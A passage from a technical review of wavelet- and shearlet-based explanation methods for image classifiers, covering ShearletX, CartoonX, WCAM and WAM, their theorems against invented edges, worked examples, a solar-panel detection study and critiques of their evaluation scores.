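$$\max_m \; \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\Phi_c\big(\mathcal{S}^{-1}(m \odot \mathcal{S}x + (1-m)\odot u)\big)\Big] - \lambda_1 \|m\|_1 - \lambda_2 \big\|\mathcal{S}^{-1}(m \odot \mathcal{S}x)\big\|_1 .$$

The explanation is the picture $\mathcal{S}^{-1}(m \odot \mathcal{S}x)$. Kolek and colleagues adapted the transform from a Python version of the software that *ShearLab 3D* (2014) describes. The transform returns 49 coefficients for each pixel and colour channel, one for each combination of scale and direction. If all three channels share one mask, the mask for a 256 by 256 image has about 3.2 million weights, 49 times as many as in WaveletX.

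All weights start at 1. Adam adjusts them for 300 steps with a step size of 0.1, and each step averages over 16 random fillings, with $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 2$. This takes 4,800 runs of the classifier, compared with CartoonX's 128,000, but ShearletX is still about five times slower than WaveletX because its transform is larger. The recommended brightness penalty is five times heavier in WaveletX, which may explain part of the difference between the two methods' pictures, although Kolek and colleagues present the methods as differing only in the representation.

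For each scale and direction, the replacement values come from a uniform distribution that reaches one standard deviation $\sigma$ either side of the mean. This distribution has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{3}$, or about $0.58\,\sigma$, so the noise is weaker than the coefficients it replaces. The redundancy of the shearlet system weakens it further. If a system stored every pixel 49 times and restored it by averaging the copies, independent noise in the copies would mostly cancel out, and its standard deviation would fall to a seventh. Independent noise in overlapping shearlets cancels for the same reason, although shearlets are not copies of each other. In the removed areas, which the published picture shows as black, the classifier therefore probably receives a nearly even grey at the average brightness of the photograph.

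Kolek and colleagues also interpret the colours in ShearletX pictures. They say the method keeps a colour that matters to the classifier, such as the green of the frog, and may distort one that does not. The mask can distort colours because it may drop either the average or the detail at one place, and the two may have different mixtures of red, green and blue. But as in CartoonX, the colour channels share one mask, which therefore cannot select a channel, so the green frog shows only that the smooth surface mattered.

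### Why a mask should not create new edges

Kolek and colleagues offer two theorems as evidence that WaveletX and ShearletX cannot draw new edges like those of the artificial barn. In both, they treat an image as a function on a continuous square and identify an edge by how slowly its coefficients shrink as the scale gets finer.

For wavelets, the measure is Lipschitz regularity. A function has regularity $\alpha$ in an area if, around every point $v$ there, it stays within $K|x-v|^\alpha$ of a polynomial. A jump in brightness has $\alpha = 0$, and the theorem counts a point as regular if $\alpha$ is at least 1 in its neighbourhood. For suitable wavelets, regularity $\alpha$ corresponds to

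$$|\langle x, \psi_{j,n} \rangle| \le C\, 2^{j(\alpha+1)} \quad \text{as } j \to -\infty .$$

From each scale to the next finer one, the coefficients halve at a jump and shrink to a quarter or less at a regular point. A mask multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, which cannot slow the decay at a regular point to halving over arbitrarily many scales, so the point stays regular.

The shearlet theorem also takes direction into account. To test a point and a direction, multiply the image by a smooth window $\phi$ around the point and compute the Fourier transform of the result. The pair is regular if, for frequencies $\xi$ near that direction and for every $k$,

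$$|\widehat{\phi f}(\xi)| \le C_k (1+|\xi|)^{-k} .$$

The wavefront set consists of all pairs that fail this test. At a point on a vertical edge, the transform decays slowly in the horizontal direction and quickly in all others. For a disc, the wavefront set consists of the points on the outline, each paired with the direction perpendicular to the outline at that point.

Kutyniok and Labate proved in *Resolution of the Wavefront Set using Continuous Shearlets* that shearlet coefficients identify the wavefront set exactly. The coefficients near a pair shrink faster than any power of $a$ as $a$ goes to zero if and only if the pair is regular. Grohs (2009) extended the result to a much larger class of shearlets in *Continuous Shearlet Frames and Resolution of the Wavefront Set*. Kolek and colleagues then argue, as they did for wavelets, that multiplying the coefficients by a bounded mask cannot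 slow their decay, so the wavefront set of the masked image lies inside that of the original.

### Testing the proofs

The wavelet theorem, as Kolek and colleagues state it, is false. It requires only that the wavelets form an orthonormal basis and each cover a bounded area, and Haar wavelets do both. An image whose brightness rises evenly from left to right has no edges, but it has non-zero Haar coefficients at every scale. Setting one of them to zero subtracts a multiple of a Haar wavelet, which has jumps, so the masked image has jumps too. The proof wrongly ignores the coarser wavelets on the grounds that only the finest scales determine regularity, which is true only if each wavelet is itself regular. Adding this condition, and requiring enough smoothness for the decay rule to hold, repairs the theorem for ordinary jumps and excludes Haar wavelets.

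The shearlet proof has a different problem. Its first step is the equation

$$\mathcal{S}(\hat{x}) = m \cdot \mathcal{S}(x),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the masked image. Kolek and colleagues justify it by the fact that the transform is invertible. In an orthonormal basis the equation holds, because every list of coefficients belongs to exactly one image. In a redundant system, most lists of coefficients are not the transform of any image. Suppose a system stores each number twice and restores it by averaging. The number 6 becomes $(6, 6)$, and a mask that drops the second copy gives $(6, 0)$. The average is 3, and transforming that gives $(3, 3)$ instead of $(6, 0)$. A coefficient that the mask had set to zero has come back.

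With shearlets, a coefficient in a smooth area could likewise pick up part of a large coefficient from an edge nearby. The theorem survives only if these contributions die out fast enough. Kutyniok and Labate bound the overlap between two shearlets for every $K > 1$:

$$|\langle \psi_{a,s,t}, \psi_{a',s',t'} \rangle| \le C_K \Big(1+\tfrac{a_1}{a_0}\Big)^{-K} \Big(1+\tfrac{|s-s'|^2}{a_1}\Big)^{-K} \Big(1+\tfrac{\|t-t'\|^2}{a_1}\Big)^{-K},$$

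where $a_0$ is the smaller of the two scales and $a_1$ the larger. Shearlets that differ clearly in scale, direction or place barely overlap, so little can leak from one to the other.

The ShearletX paper contains most of what a correct proof needs. We pick a point and a direction that are regular in the original image, then divide the shearlets that make up the masked image into three groups.

- Shearlets near the point and near the direction have rapidly shrinking coefficients, and the mask can only make them smaller. One of Kutyniok and Labate's lemmas covers this case. It applies to any rapidly shrinking coefficients, whether or not they are the transform of an image, and so avoids the faulty equation.
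- Shearlets centred away from the point fade so quickly with distance that, at fine scales, they add only something smooth there.
- Shearlets near the point but in other directions have their frequencies in a narrow wedge around their own direction. At fine scales, the wedge does not include the direction under test.

The coarse part of the image is smooth under any bounded mask. Grohs's estimates for a wider class of shearlets also support the conclusion, because they depend only on the absolute values of the coefficients, which a mask with weights between 0 and 1 cannot increase. The conclusion is therefore very likely right for smooth continuous shearlets, although the published argument does not prove it.

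The software is further from these assumptions. ShearLab's shearlets cover a bounded area, while the version of the theorem that Kolek and colleagues cite requires infinitely many vanishing moments. Grohs also gives a version for finitely many, but it guarantees smoothness only up to a certain order. The inverse transform of a redundant system also generally rebuilds the image from a second set of functions, the dual system. According to Grohs, it is difficult to determine whether the dual can have the same structure as the shearlets. The argument with three groups works only if the dual functions are equally well localised.

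### What the theorems leave open for digital images

Both theorems describe the limit as the scale shrinks to zero, but a digital image has no detail finer than a pixel. Its pixel values could come from a smooth function that rises steeply between neighbouring pixels. That function has no edges in the theorems' sense, before or after masking, so the theorems do not rule out anything a viewer would notice.

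The constant pieces of Haar wavelets can also create false edges. A row of pixels with brightness 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 has an average of 4.5 and a coarsest Haar difference of −2. Keeping only these two values gives four pixels of 2.5 followed by four of 6.5, a jump of 4 in a row where neighbouring pixels differed by only 1. A smoother wavelet would turn the jump into a slope, but a slope only two or three pixels wide still looks like an edge.

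A simpler argument, which doesn't require taking a limit, explains why wavelet masks create fewer false patterns than pixel masks. A pixel mask can create any pattern in a patch of uniform grey sky. The wavelet detail coefficients for that patch are zero, so they stay zero whatever weights the mask gives them. That leaves only the approximation coefficients, which, with five scales and smooth wavelets, can produce nothing finer than soft blobs about 32 pixels across. Shearlets have a similar coarse part with the same limitation.

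Kolek and colleagues use the hallucination score to count new edges in their experiments, and conclude from the results that the theorems approximately hold for digital images. The low counts are useful evidence about the two methods, but they would be just as convincing without the theorems.

Even a perfect guarantee against new edges would not rule out artifacts caused by removing edges. The cat in the CartoonX picture of the dog and the armchair may be one such artifact.

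### The harp, the throne, the crab and the iron

Kolek and colleagues show ShearletX's results on four photographs next to those of six other methods. A VGG network, a standard convolutional classifier, labelled the first two photographs correctly.

In the photograph of a child playing a harp, only ShearletX keeps the harp and removes most of the child. Shearlets can separate a harp string from the edge of a sleeve that crosses it at one pixel, because the two have different directions and so different coefficients, whereas a pixel mask has a single weight for both.

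The second photograph shows a throne among other decorations, and ShearletX separates the throne from them. Guided Backprop, a gradient method, highlights many unrelated edges along with the throne, including those of the floor tiles, and Kolek and colleagues compare it to an edge detector. Grad-CAM and the smooth pixel mask mark only a rough area covering part of the throne. This example is the clearest case for ShearletX because the throne has intricate outlines and anyone can check the result against the photograph.

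The other two are mistakes by MobileNetV3-Small, which labelled a picture of clothes hangers as a crab and a soccer ball as an iron. According to Kolek and colleagues, only ShearletX reveals the crab and the iron that the network detected. Selecting edges is most likely to mislead in these cases, because hangers have many curved lines, the objective rewards any subset that makes "crab" more probable, and the people who recognised the crab already knew the label.

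An experimenter could test Kolek and colleagues' reading by running ShearletX on the hangers again with a different target, such as "spider" or "umbrella", to which the network had given a low probability. If convincing spiders and umbrellas also appeared, the crab would be better evidence of what the search can assemble from hangers than of why the network made its mistake. If only the crab appeared, their reading would be much stronger.

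## Scoring wavelet coefficients instead of selecting them

A mask method such as ShearletX returns one set of coefficients for one class and one penalty, so checking whether it would also find a spider among the clothes hangers takes a complete new search. Attribution methods instead score the coefficients, as many saliency maps score pixels, and the reader decides how many to look at. A group around Mines Paris and the French grid operator RTE built two such methods for wavelets. WCAM changes the coefficients at random and measures how much the classifier's output varies. WAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each coefficient.

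### Random masks and shares of variance

Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023) introduced the Wavelet sCale Attribution Method (WCAM) in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*. It works as follows for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph.

1. Compute the DWT and arrange the coefficients in a square as large as the image, with the approximation coefficients in one corner and the detail arrays around them.
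2. Divide this square into 28 by 28 cells of 64 coefficients each.
3. Draw a mask that gives each of the 784 cells a number between 0 and 1, and multiply the cell's coefficients by that number in all three colour channels.
4. Apply the inverse DWT and run the classifier on the resulting image.
5. Repeat this with many masks, and estimate how much of the variation in the output is due to each cell.

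Each cell's score is a Sobol index, the share of the output's variance attributed to that cell. The first-order index includes only the cell's own effect. WCAM uses the total index, which also includes the cell's interactions with other cells.

Suppose there are two cells and a mask keeps or removes each with probability one half. If the classifier outputs 1 only when both are present, the output is 1 a quarter of the time, so its variance is $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac34 = \tfrac{3}{16}$. The average output is 1/2 when the first cell is present and 0 when it is absent, and these averages have a variance of 1/16. The first-order index is therefore 1/3 for each cell. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction and counts towards both total indices, which are 2/3 each. If the classifier instead outputs 1 whenever the two cells are in the same state, both first-order indices are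 0 and both total indices are 1. Matching pursuit had no basis for choosing either cell in such a case, but the total index is high for both.

To estimate the total index of cell $k$, Kasmi and colleagues draw $N$ pairs of masks, $A_j$ and $B_j$. They copy each $A_j$ and replace only its value for cell $k$ with the one from $B_j$, which gives a third mask $C_j^{(k)}$. The estimate compares the classifier's outputs $f$ for the two versions:

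$$\hat S_{T_k} = \frac{1}{2N\hat V} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left[ f(A_j) - f\big(C_j^{(k)}\big) \right]^2 ,$$

where $\hat V$ is the estimated variance of the output. With $K$ cells, this takes $N(K+2)$ runs of the classifier. Kasmi and colleagues set $N = 8$, so one explanation takes 6,288 runs. They need no gradients, so WCAM also works on a classifier that returns nothing but its output.

Eight comparisons per cell are few, because each cell's own sum then has only eight terms, and an error in that sum can change the ranking. An error in $\hat V$ does not change the ranking, because it rescales all the cells equally. Kasmi and colleagues chose eight partly by looking at maps made with 2 to 32 comparisons, which is a reasonable way to check the brightest areas but not the order of the cells below them. A share of variance also has no sign, so a cell that counts against the class can rank as high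 as one that supports it.

Each cell is a block of 8 by 8 coefficients rather than a single coefficient. A cell covers 16 by 16 pixels at the finest scale, 32 by 32 at the next, and 64 by 64 at the third. With three scales, the approximation array is 28 by 28 coefficients, or three and a half cells across, so some cells contain coefficients from two scales.

In a photograph of a fox, WCAM marks the ear and a hind leg. The ear matters at scales of 1 to 2 pixels, which Kasmi and colleagues interpret as fur, and 2 to 4 pixels, which they interpret as the ear's shape. The leg matters only at 4 to 8 pixels, as an outline. A pixel heat map would show the same two places but not the scales at which they matter.

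Adding up the indices at each scale and orientation gives a scale profile of the decision. Kasmi and colleagues compared the profiles of 50 images in each of 20 ImageNet classes. The profiles of two images from the same class differed about as much as those of two random images, and they conclude that the network does not necessarily use the same factors for different members of a class. They may be right, but the profiles could also differ when the network uses the same feature at different sizes. A fox photographed from twice the distance appears half as large, so a network that recognised it by the same ear would rely on a finer scale.

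### The gradient through the inverse transform

WAM replaces the thousands of runs with a gradient. For two pixels $p$ and $q$, the inverse Haar transform is $p = a + d$ and $q = a - d$. By the chain rule, the class score $f$ then has the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial q}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial d} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial q}.$$

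Compare a classifier that responds to brightness with one that responds to an edge:

| Class score | Gradient for $p$, $q$ | Gradient for $a$, $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p + q$ | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| $p - q$ | 1, −1 | 0, 2 |

A saliency map of absolute pixel gradients is the same for both classifiers. The wavelet gradient is nonzero only for the average with the first classifier and only for the difference with the second.

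For a whole image, the derivative with respect to coefficient $z_i$ is the inner product of the pixel gradient with the wavelet that $z_i$ multiplies in the inverse transform. With an orthonormal wavelet, these derivatives together are the DWT of the pixel gradient. WAM's raw gradient therefore contains the same information as the pixel gradient, sorted by scale and orientation, including the noise that makes pixel gradients hard to read.

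Kasmi and colleagues deal with the static by adapting two methods for pixels. The smoothed variant applies SmoothGrad to the wavelet gradient. The path-integrated variant applies Integrated Gradients to the coefficients, from a baseline $z_0$, usually all zeros, to the image's coefficients $z$:

$$\gamma_i = (z_i - z_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial (f \circ \mathcal{W}^{-1})}{\partial z_i}\big(z_0 + \alpha (z - z_0)\big)\, d\alpha .$$

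Pixels $p = 8$ and $q = 2$ give $a = 5$ and $d = 3$. If the class score is $\max(0,\, p - q - 2)$, it is 4 for this pair. Along the path from black, the class score stays at zero for the first third and then rises. The average gradient for $d$ is therefore $2 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac43$, and its score is $3 \cdot \tfrac43 = 4$. The average $a$ scores 0. Integrated Gradients on the pixels gives $5\tfrac13$ and $-1\tfrac13$, which also add up to 4 but suggest that the bright pixel alone produced the class score.

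### Why the scores add up for every wavelet

In both versions of the example, the scores add up to the change in the classifier's output, a property of Integrated Gradients called completeness. The WAM paper proves it for the path-integrated variant if the inverse transform is differentiable almost everywhere. According to the proof, a smooth mother wavelet ensures this, "e.g., with Daubechies but not with Haar wavelets".

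The exclusion of Haar is a mistake. The inverse transform is a weighted sum of wavelets,

$$x = \sum_i z_i \psi_i ,$$

and the derivative of $x$ with respect to $z_i$ is just $\psi_i$. The jumps in a Haar wavelet are jumps from one pixel to the next. As a function of the coefficient, each pixel changes along a straight line, as $p = a + d$ does. Completeness therefore holds for Haar on the same terms as for any other wavelet, and the only real condition concerns the classifier. The group's own web page, *Application cases of the Wavelet Attribution Method*, gives the better reason, which is that the usual guarantees carry over when the transform is linear.

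Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, prove completeness for any invertible transform that is differentiable in both directions, and name the Haar transform as one case. They extend this to transforms with complex coefficients, such as Fourier's, by treating the real and imaginary parts as two coordinates. To show why the choice of transform matters, they built a small network by hand that separates waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz, using one filter for each. Integrated Gradients highlighted regularly spaced moments when applied to the time points, which reveals little about how the network works. It highlighted the one frequency in the wave when applied to Fourier coefficients. This is stronger evidence than an attractive map from a trained network, because Kechris and colleagues knew the correct answer in advance. Tran, Doan and colleagues (2025),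 in *MIX*, use Haar coefficients to explain time series classifiers, combining views at several resolutions.

Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, and the path determines how that sum is divided. If the class score is $z_1 z_2$ and both coefficients rise together from 0 to 1, each receives a score of 1/2. If $z_1$ rises first and $z_2$ follows, $z_1$ receives 0 and $z_2$ receives 1. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) score pixels as usual but change the path so that the main structure of the image appears before its details. They aim to keep fine-scale noise from disturbing the gradient early in the path, and they report cleaner maps.

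Kim and colleagues order the content by singular value decomposition, which writes the difference between image and baseline as a sum of patterns, each the product of one row profile and one column profile. They add the strongest patterns first. They acknowledge that this ranks patterns by energy, and that strong patterns in natural images tend to be coarse but are not always. A checkerboard of single pixels with values 8 and 2 is an exception because it consists of only two such patterns, an even grey and the alternation itself, so the finest detail an image can contain is added second. A path that added wavelet coefficients from coarse to fine would avoid this problem.

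### What a total by scale depends on

Summing WAM's scores over all positions at one scale shows how much the decision depends on that scale. Kasmi and colleagues use these totals to compare ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. They also display the scores as a map of the wavelet coefficients and as a separate heat map for each scale. For a picture of an elephant, the heat maps mark the trunk and ears at fine, intermediate and coarse scales.

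The smoothed variant highlights places within each scale, while the path-integrated variant highlights differences between scales. *Feature attribution in the Wavelet domain*, a second page by the group, reports that path integration shows approximation coefficients to be relatively more important than detail coefficients.

That result arises partly because the path-integrated score multiplies each gradient by the size of the coefficient. Approximation coefficients are usually by far the largest, because they hold the brightness of whole blocks. The result depends just as much on the baseline. For the classifier that computes $p + q$, an average coefficient of 5 scores 10 when the path starts from black, but 0 when it starts from an even grey of brightness 5. With a black baseline, a large total for the coarsest scale may therefore mean only that the photograph is not black.

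One advantage of multiplying by the coefficient is that path-integrated totals do not depend on how the software scales its wavelets. Storing a coefficient at half its size doubles its gradient, so the product is unchanged. Plain and smoothed gradients do change with the scaling. For example, the gradient for a block of 32 by 32 pixels is the sum of 1,024 pixel gradients with simple averages, but that sum divided by 32 with an orthonormal wavelet. This supports the WAM paper's advice to use the path-integrated variant for comparing scales.

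For path-integrated scores, however, a scale's importance at a given place does depend on the choice of wavelet, contrary to the paper's claim. Take the row of pixels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and a classifier that adds up the rises within the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8), which gives 4. With the Haar wavelet, the four fine-scale coefficients receive the entire score. With a four-pixel Daubechies wavelet, the fine-scale coefficients are zero on a constant slope, so that scale receives nothing apart from effects at the ends of the row.

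As a check, Kasmi and colleagues computed two benchmark scores for images with Haar, Daubechies and CDF wavelets, and each score was the same to the eighth decimal with all three. They take this as confirmation, but three different sets of coefficients should produce at least slightly different rankings. It seems more likely that the choice of wavelet had no effect on the evaluation.

### Ranking compared with selection

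The methods differ greatly in cost:

| Method | Result | Classifier runs per image | Gradients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartoonX | one mask | 128,000 | yes |
| ShearletX | one mask | 4,800 | yes |
| WCAM | a score for each cell | 6,288 | no |
| WAM, plain gradient | a score for each coefficient | 1 | yes |

WAM's other variants multiply its computation by the number of noisy copies or steps along the path, but they still need far less than a mask search. Users can also view any number of top-ranked coefficients, such as the top 1% and then the top 5%, from the same scores, whereas a mask method needs a new search with a different penalty to change the number.

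The few highest-ranked coefficients are not guaranteed to be enough for the decision. Suppose a class score is $6 z_1 z_2 + 4 z_3$ and all three coefficients equal 1. The path-integrated scores are 3, 3 and 4, which add up to the full output of 10. Keeping only the top two, $z_3$ and one of the others, gives an output of 4, even though their scores add up to 7. The best pair is $z_1$ and $z_2$, with an output of 6. A mask search can find that pair because it tests coefficients together, but it may also get stuck in a worse solution.

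Whether a ranked set is sufficient therefore has to be tested separately. In the WCAM paper, Kasmi and colleagues do this by restoring coefficients in ranked order until the classifier gives the right label. The resulting set is sufficient when all other coefficients are zero, but it is not necessarily small. For sound, the WAM paper mixes a crow's call with equally loud white noise, which doesn't change the label, and rebuilds the recording from the top-ranked coefficients. Most of the noise disappears, which suggests that these coefficients mainly capture the crow's call, but the paper concedes that picking coefficients this way does not produce explanations suitable for listening.

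Kasmi and colleagues call WCAM's computational demands its main limitation, and these become prohibitive for large images. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) puts WCAM's running time for one microscope slide of more than a billion pixels at 45,939 seconds, nearly 13 hours, compared with 6.3 seconds for the paper's own method, WaFR. WaFR also needs no gradients. It replaces a region with its block averages, observes the change in the class score, and divides the region into quarters only if the change is large. The median slide takes 176 runs. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that if two distant regions each suffice for the diagnosis, this search may miss both, because removing either one changes nothing.

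Unlike WCAM and WAM, WaFR scores patches of the image and uses Haar wavelets to describe the map of scores, so that a single number can stand for a large region of similar importance. The wavelets contribute little. When Danese and colleagues removed them, one benchmark score for ordinary photographs got slightly worse and another slightly better, and on large images hardly anything changed. Removing the search by quarters had a much larger effect. On synthetic images with a known target, it reduced the share of maps whose highest point lay on the target from 99.7% to 66.5%.

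### Solar panels from the air

In aerial photographs, each scale corresponds to a size on the ground, which makes a total by scale easier to interpret. RTE needs to know how many solar panels are on French roofs, and complete registers often do not exist. Networks can find the panels in aerial images but tend to fail on images from a new source. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2024) investigated this failure in *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models*. The figures below come from the preprint; a revised version appeared in the journal *Environmental Data Science* in April 2025.

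The data include 7,686 installations that both Google and IGN, the French mapping agency, photographed. Kasmi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on Google images reduced to 20 cm per pixel. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of panels found with the share of detections that are correct.

| Test images | F1 score | Share of panels missed |
|---|---|---|
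| Google, 20 cm per pixel | 0.98 | 1% |
| Google, outside France | 0.98 | 1% |
| Google, 10 cm per pixel | 0.89 | 19% |
| IGN, 20 cm per pixel | 0.46 | 68% |

The IGN images show the same roofs at the same resolution, so the drop must come mainly from the camera, the processing and the conditions when they were taken.

WCAM maps of individual images suggest why the network failed. On one Google image, the network relied on the grid pattern of a panel at the scale of 4 to 8 pixels. The pattern was missing from the paired IGN image, and the network did not recognise the panel there. In another pair, the important cells shifted from the panel to objects beside it.

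The statistics support this account only in part. Across 4,321 image pairs, the predicted probability changed more when the coarse-scale content of the two photographs was less similar, with a correlation of −0.41, but that similarity was measured from the images alone, without WCAM. When Kasmi and colleagues compared the change in WCAM's scale profile with the change in probability, the correlation was 0.18 with a p-value of 0.19, which chance could easily produce. They nevertheless conclude that WCAM consistently captures the network's change in behaviour. Those two figures imply a sample of only about 55 image pairs, so a larger one might settle the question.

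A second argument uses the scattering transform, a feature extractor made of fixed wavelets, with a simple classifier on top. The classifier's F1 score was 0.57 on Google images and 0.59 on IGN images, and Kasmi and colleagues infer that the transform's clean fine-scale features carry over from one source to the other. However, random guessing scored 0.47, so the classifier had little accuracy to lose when the source changed.

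They then tried two changes to the training. The first blurred the Google images to remove the finest details. The second also set a random 20% of the wavelet coefficients at chosen scales to zero, so that the network could not depend on any one of them. On IGN images, the ordinary network in this comparison had an F1 score of 0.44. Blurring alone raised it to 0.74, but the network then reported panels in half of the images that had none. Blurring and zeroing coefficients together gave an F1 score of 0.58 and a false alarm rate of 13%, while the best existing technique they tried scored 0.51. The combined method still missed 53% of the panels, compared with 4% for a network trained on IGN images.

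Kasmi and colleagues place the unreliable detail at 10 to 20 cm on the ground, the finest scale of the original Google images. But the network's training images had 20 cm pixels, which are too coarse to show detail that small, so the correct range is probably 20 to 40 cm. Their practical advice does not depend on the exact range. A network trained on the less detailed IGN images scored 0.91 on Google images, so sharper training images are not necessarily better.

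## How the explanations are tested, and what the tests show

If an explanation has found the right wavelet coefficients, keeping only them should preserve the classifier's output, and removing them should change it. Most tests of wavelet-sparse explanations check this by editing the image and running the classifier again. The tests differ in how they divide the image into parts and what they replace the removed parts with, and both choices affect which method scores best.

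### Rate-distortion curves for CartoonX

Kolek and colleagues tested CartoonX on 100 random ImageNet photographs. For each explanation method, they ranked the parts of the image by relevance, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the rest with random values. The parts were wavelet coefficients for CartoonX and pixels for its competitors. They then measured the distortion, which is the Euclidean distance between the classifier's class probabilities before and after the change. Distortion reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{2}$ when all the probability moves from one class to another.

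A rate-distortion curve plots distortion against the share of parts kept. With a good explanation, the curve falls steeply at first, because a few parts restore most of the output. CartoonX's curve fell most steeply at first. In the reverse experiment, which randomised the most relevant parts first, CartoonX also produced the steepest early rise in distortion.

A third plot compared CartoonX with Pixel RDE at several values of the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. CartoonX had lower distortion and a lower average mask weight at every value. Kolek and colleagues had found the same advantage in their earlier paper on the general framework, using one penalty setting for each method.

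All three CartoonX experiments drew replacement values from the same kind of Gaussian noise that CartoonX uses during its search. This gives CartoonX an advantage over methods such as Grad-CAM, which do not optimise against that noise. The comparison with Pixel RDE is fairer in this respect, because Pixel RDE also searches for a mask that withstands Gaussian noise. Repeating the test with blur or zeros would show how much of CartoonX's lead depends on the noise.

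Kolek and colleagues also checked whether wavelets have a built-in advantage by comparing randomly chosen wavelet coefficients with randomly chosen pixels as baselines. Keeping random coefficients was not inherently more efficient than keeping random pixels. This rules out the simplest objection, that any set of wavelet coefficients preserves a decision better than the same number of pixels.

But wavelets compress images well because a few large coefficients hold most of the squared brightness, and a random choice ignores this. A random sixteenth of the coefficients holds about 6% of a photograph's squared brightness on average, while the largest sixteenth held 99.5% in Mallat's example. CartoonX therefore needs to beat a baseline that ranks coefficients by size alone, which the published comparison does not include.

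### The reproducibility study

The independent study by Dubbeldam, Eijpe and colleagues (2023), *[Re] On the Reproducibility of CartoonX* examined three claims about CartoonX and supported all of them.

The first claim was that CartoonX extracts the relevant piecewise smooth parts of an image and that people find the results easier to interpret. The researchers who studied this claim agreed with it, but they relied on their own judgement, and neither the CartoonX paper nor the ShearletX paper reports an experiment with other people. In such an experiment, participants could see an explanation and predict how the classifier will label an edited version of the photograph. If they predicted no better than people who had seen only the photograph, they would have learned little about the classifier from the explanation.

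The second claim was that CartoonX achieves lower distortion with fewer coefficients than other methods. No public code existed for these experiments, so Dubbeldam and colleagues wrote their own. They reproduced most of the results, and where their figures did not match exactly, CartoonX still performed better than the other methods. A programming error in the original experiments is therefore unlikely to explain its lead. However, repeating the same experiments could not show whether the noise or the wavelet basis favours CartoonX.

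The third claim was that CartoonX is model-agnostic. The study supports this with experiments on a Vision Transformer. Because that model also provides gradients, the experiments don't show that CartoonX would work on a classifier that returns only its output.

The study also found that some settings were unclear from both the original paper and its code. Kolek's group supplied clarifications when asked.

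### Counting invented edges

For ShearletX, Kolek and colleagues introduced two scores. The hallucination score measures explanation artifacts by counting edges that the mask has added:

$$\mathrm{HS} = \frac{\text{edge pixels in the explanation but not in the image}}{\text{edge pixels in the image}} .$$

Suppose a photograph has 1,000 edge pixels and the explanation has 300, 20 of which are not in the photograph. The score is then $20/1{,}000 = 0.02$. According to Kolek and colleagues, a score of around 0.01 means that very few artificial edges are visible.

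Dividing by the number of edge pixels in the photograph makes sparse explanations look better than they are. If an explanation had only 25 edge pixels and 20 of them were new, its score would still be 0.02, even though the mask had created most of the edges the reader sees. A blank picture would score zero, the best possible score. It would help to also report the share of the explanation's own edges that are new, which is 7% in the earlier example and 80% in this one.

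Kolek and colleagues computed the score for 500 random ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-18 classifier. Smooth pixel masks had the best scores, very close to zero. ShearletX and WaveletX had moderately higher averages, and ShearletX did slightly better than WaveletX. Pixel masks without a smoothness constraint did far worse than all three, and their worst cases were much worse than those of the two wavelet-type methods. The results support the claim that ShearletX and WaveletX add few edges, but the smooth pixel mask is the better choice if the only goal is to avoid artifacts.

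### Paying for information

The second score, conciseness-preciseness (CP), rewards explanations that preserve the class probability with little information:

$$\mathrm{CP} = \frac{\text{retained class probability}}{\text{retained image information}} .$$

The numerator is the class probability after masking divided by the probability before. Kolek and colleagues measured the information in three ways. The simplest, CP-$\ell_1$, adds up the absolute values of the masked coefficients and divides by the same sum for the original image. Take the toy image with coefficients $(10, 6, 1, 0.5)$ and the classifier that depends on the third alone:

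| Coefficients kept | Retained probability | Retained information | CP-$\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.571 | 0.03 |
| 10 and 6 | 0.018 | 0.914 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.057 | 17.5 |

The score identifies the right coefficient here. But because it is a ratio, it can also be higher for an explanation that doesn't preserve the classifier's decision. An explanation that retains a tenth of the probability with a thousandth of the information scores 100, while one that retains all of the probability with a twentieth of the information scores 20.

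CP-$\ell_1$ also depends on how the software scales its coefficients. For the row of pixels 8, 8, 8, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, the non-zero Haar coefficients are 4.25, 2.25, 1.5 and 3 if the software uses simple averages. An explanation that keeps only the last coefficient retains 27% of their total, so it scores 3.7 if the class probability is unchanged. With orthonormal wavelets, the coefficients are about 12.0, 6.4, 3.0 and 4.2, so the same explanation retains 17% of the total and scores 6.0.

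The second version, CP-$\ell_1$ Pixel, avoids this by adding up absolute pixel values for every method. However, ShearletX and WaveletX penalise that sum during their search, while the smooth pixel mask does not. A good score for them shows that their optimisation worked, which is weaker evidence than a good score on a measure that no method optimised.

The third version, CP-Entropy, measures how widely the energy is spread. With $p_i$ as coefficient $i$'s share of the sum of squares, it uses

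$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

which equals $k$ when $k$ coefficients share the energy equally. Retained information is this number after masking divided by its value before.

This measure can rise when a mask removes coefficients. For coefficients 10, 1, 1 and 1, the effective number is about 1.2, because the 10 holds nearly all the energy. Dropping the 10 leaves three equal coefficients and an effective number of 3, so the "retained information" is about 250%. In a photograph, the coarse-scale coefficients usually hold most of the energy, and the brightness penalty in ShearletX favors masks that drop them, so the flaw probably counts against ShearletX.

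On the same 500 photographs, ShearletX beat both WaveletX and smooth pixel masks on all three versions. The unconstrained pixel mask had the highest CP-Entropy score, but Kolek and colleagues disqualified it because it creates artificial edges. That is reasonable, since the evidence it gives the classifier may not be in the photograph, but it means ShearletX leads on CP-Entropy only among the methods that avoid artifacts.

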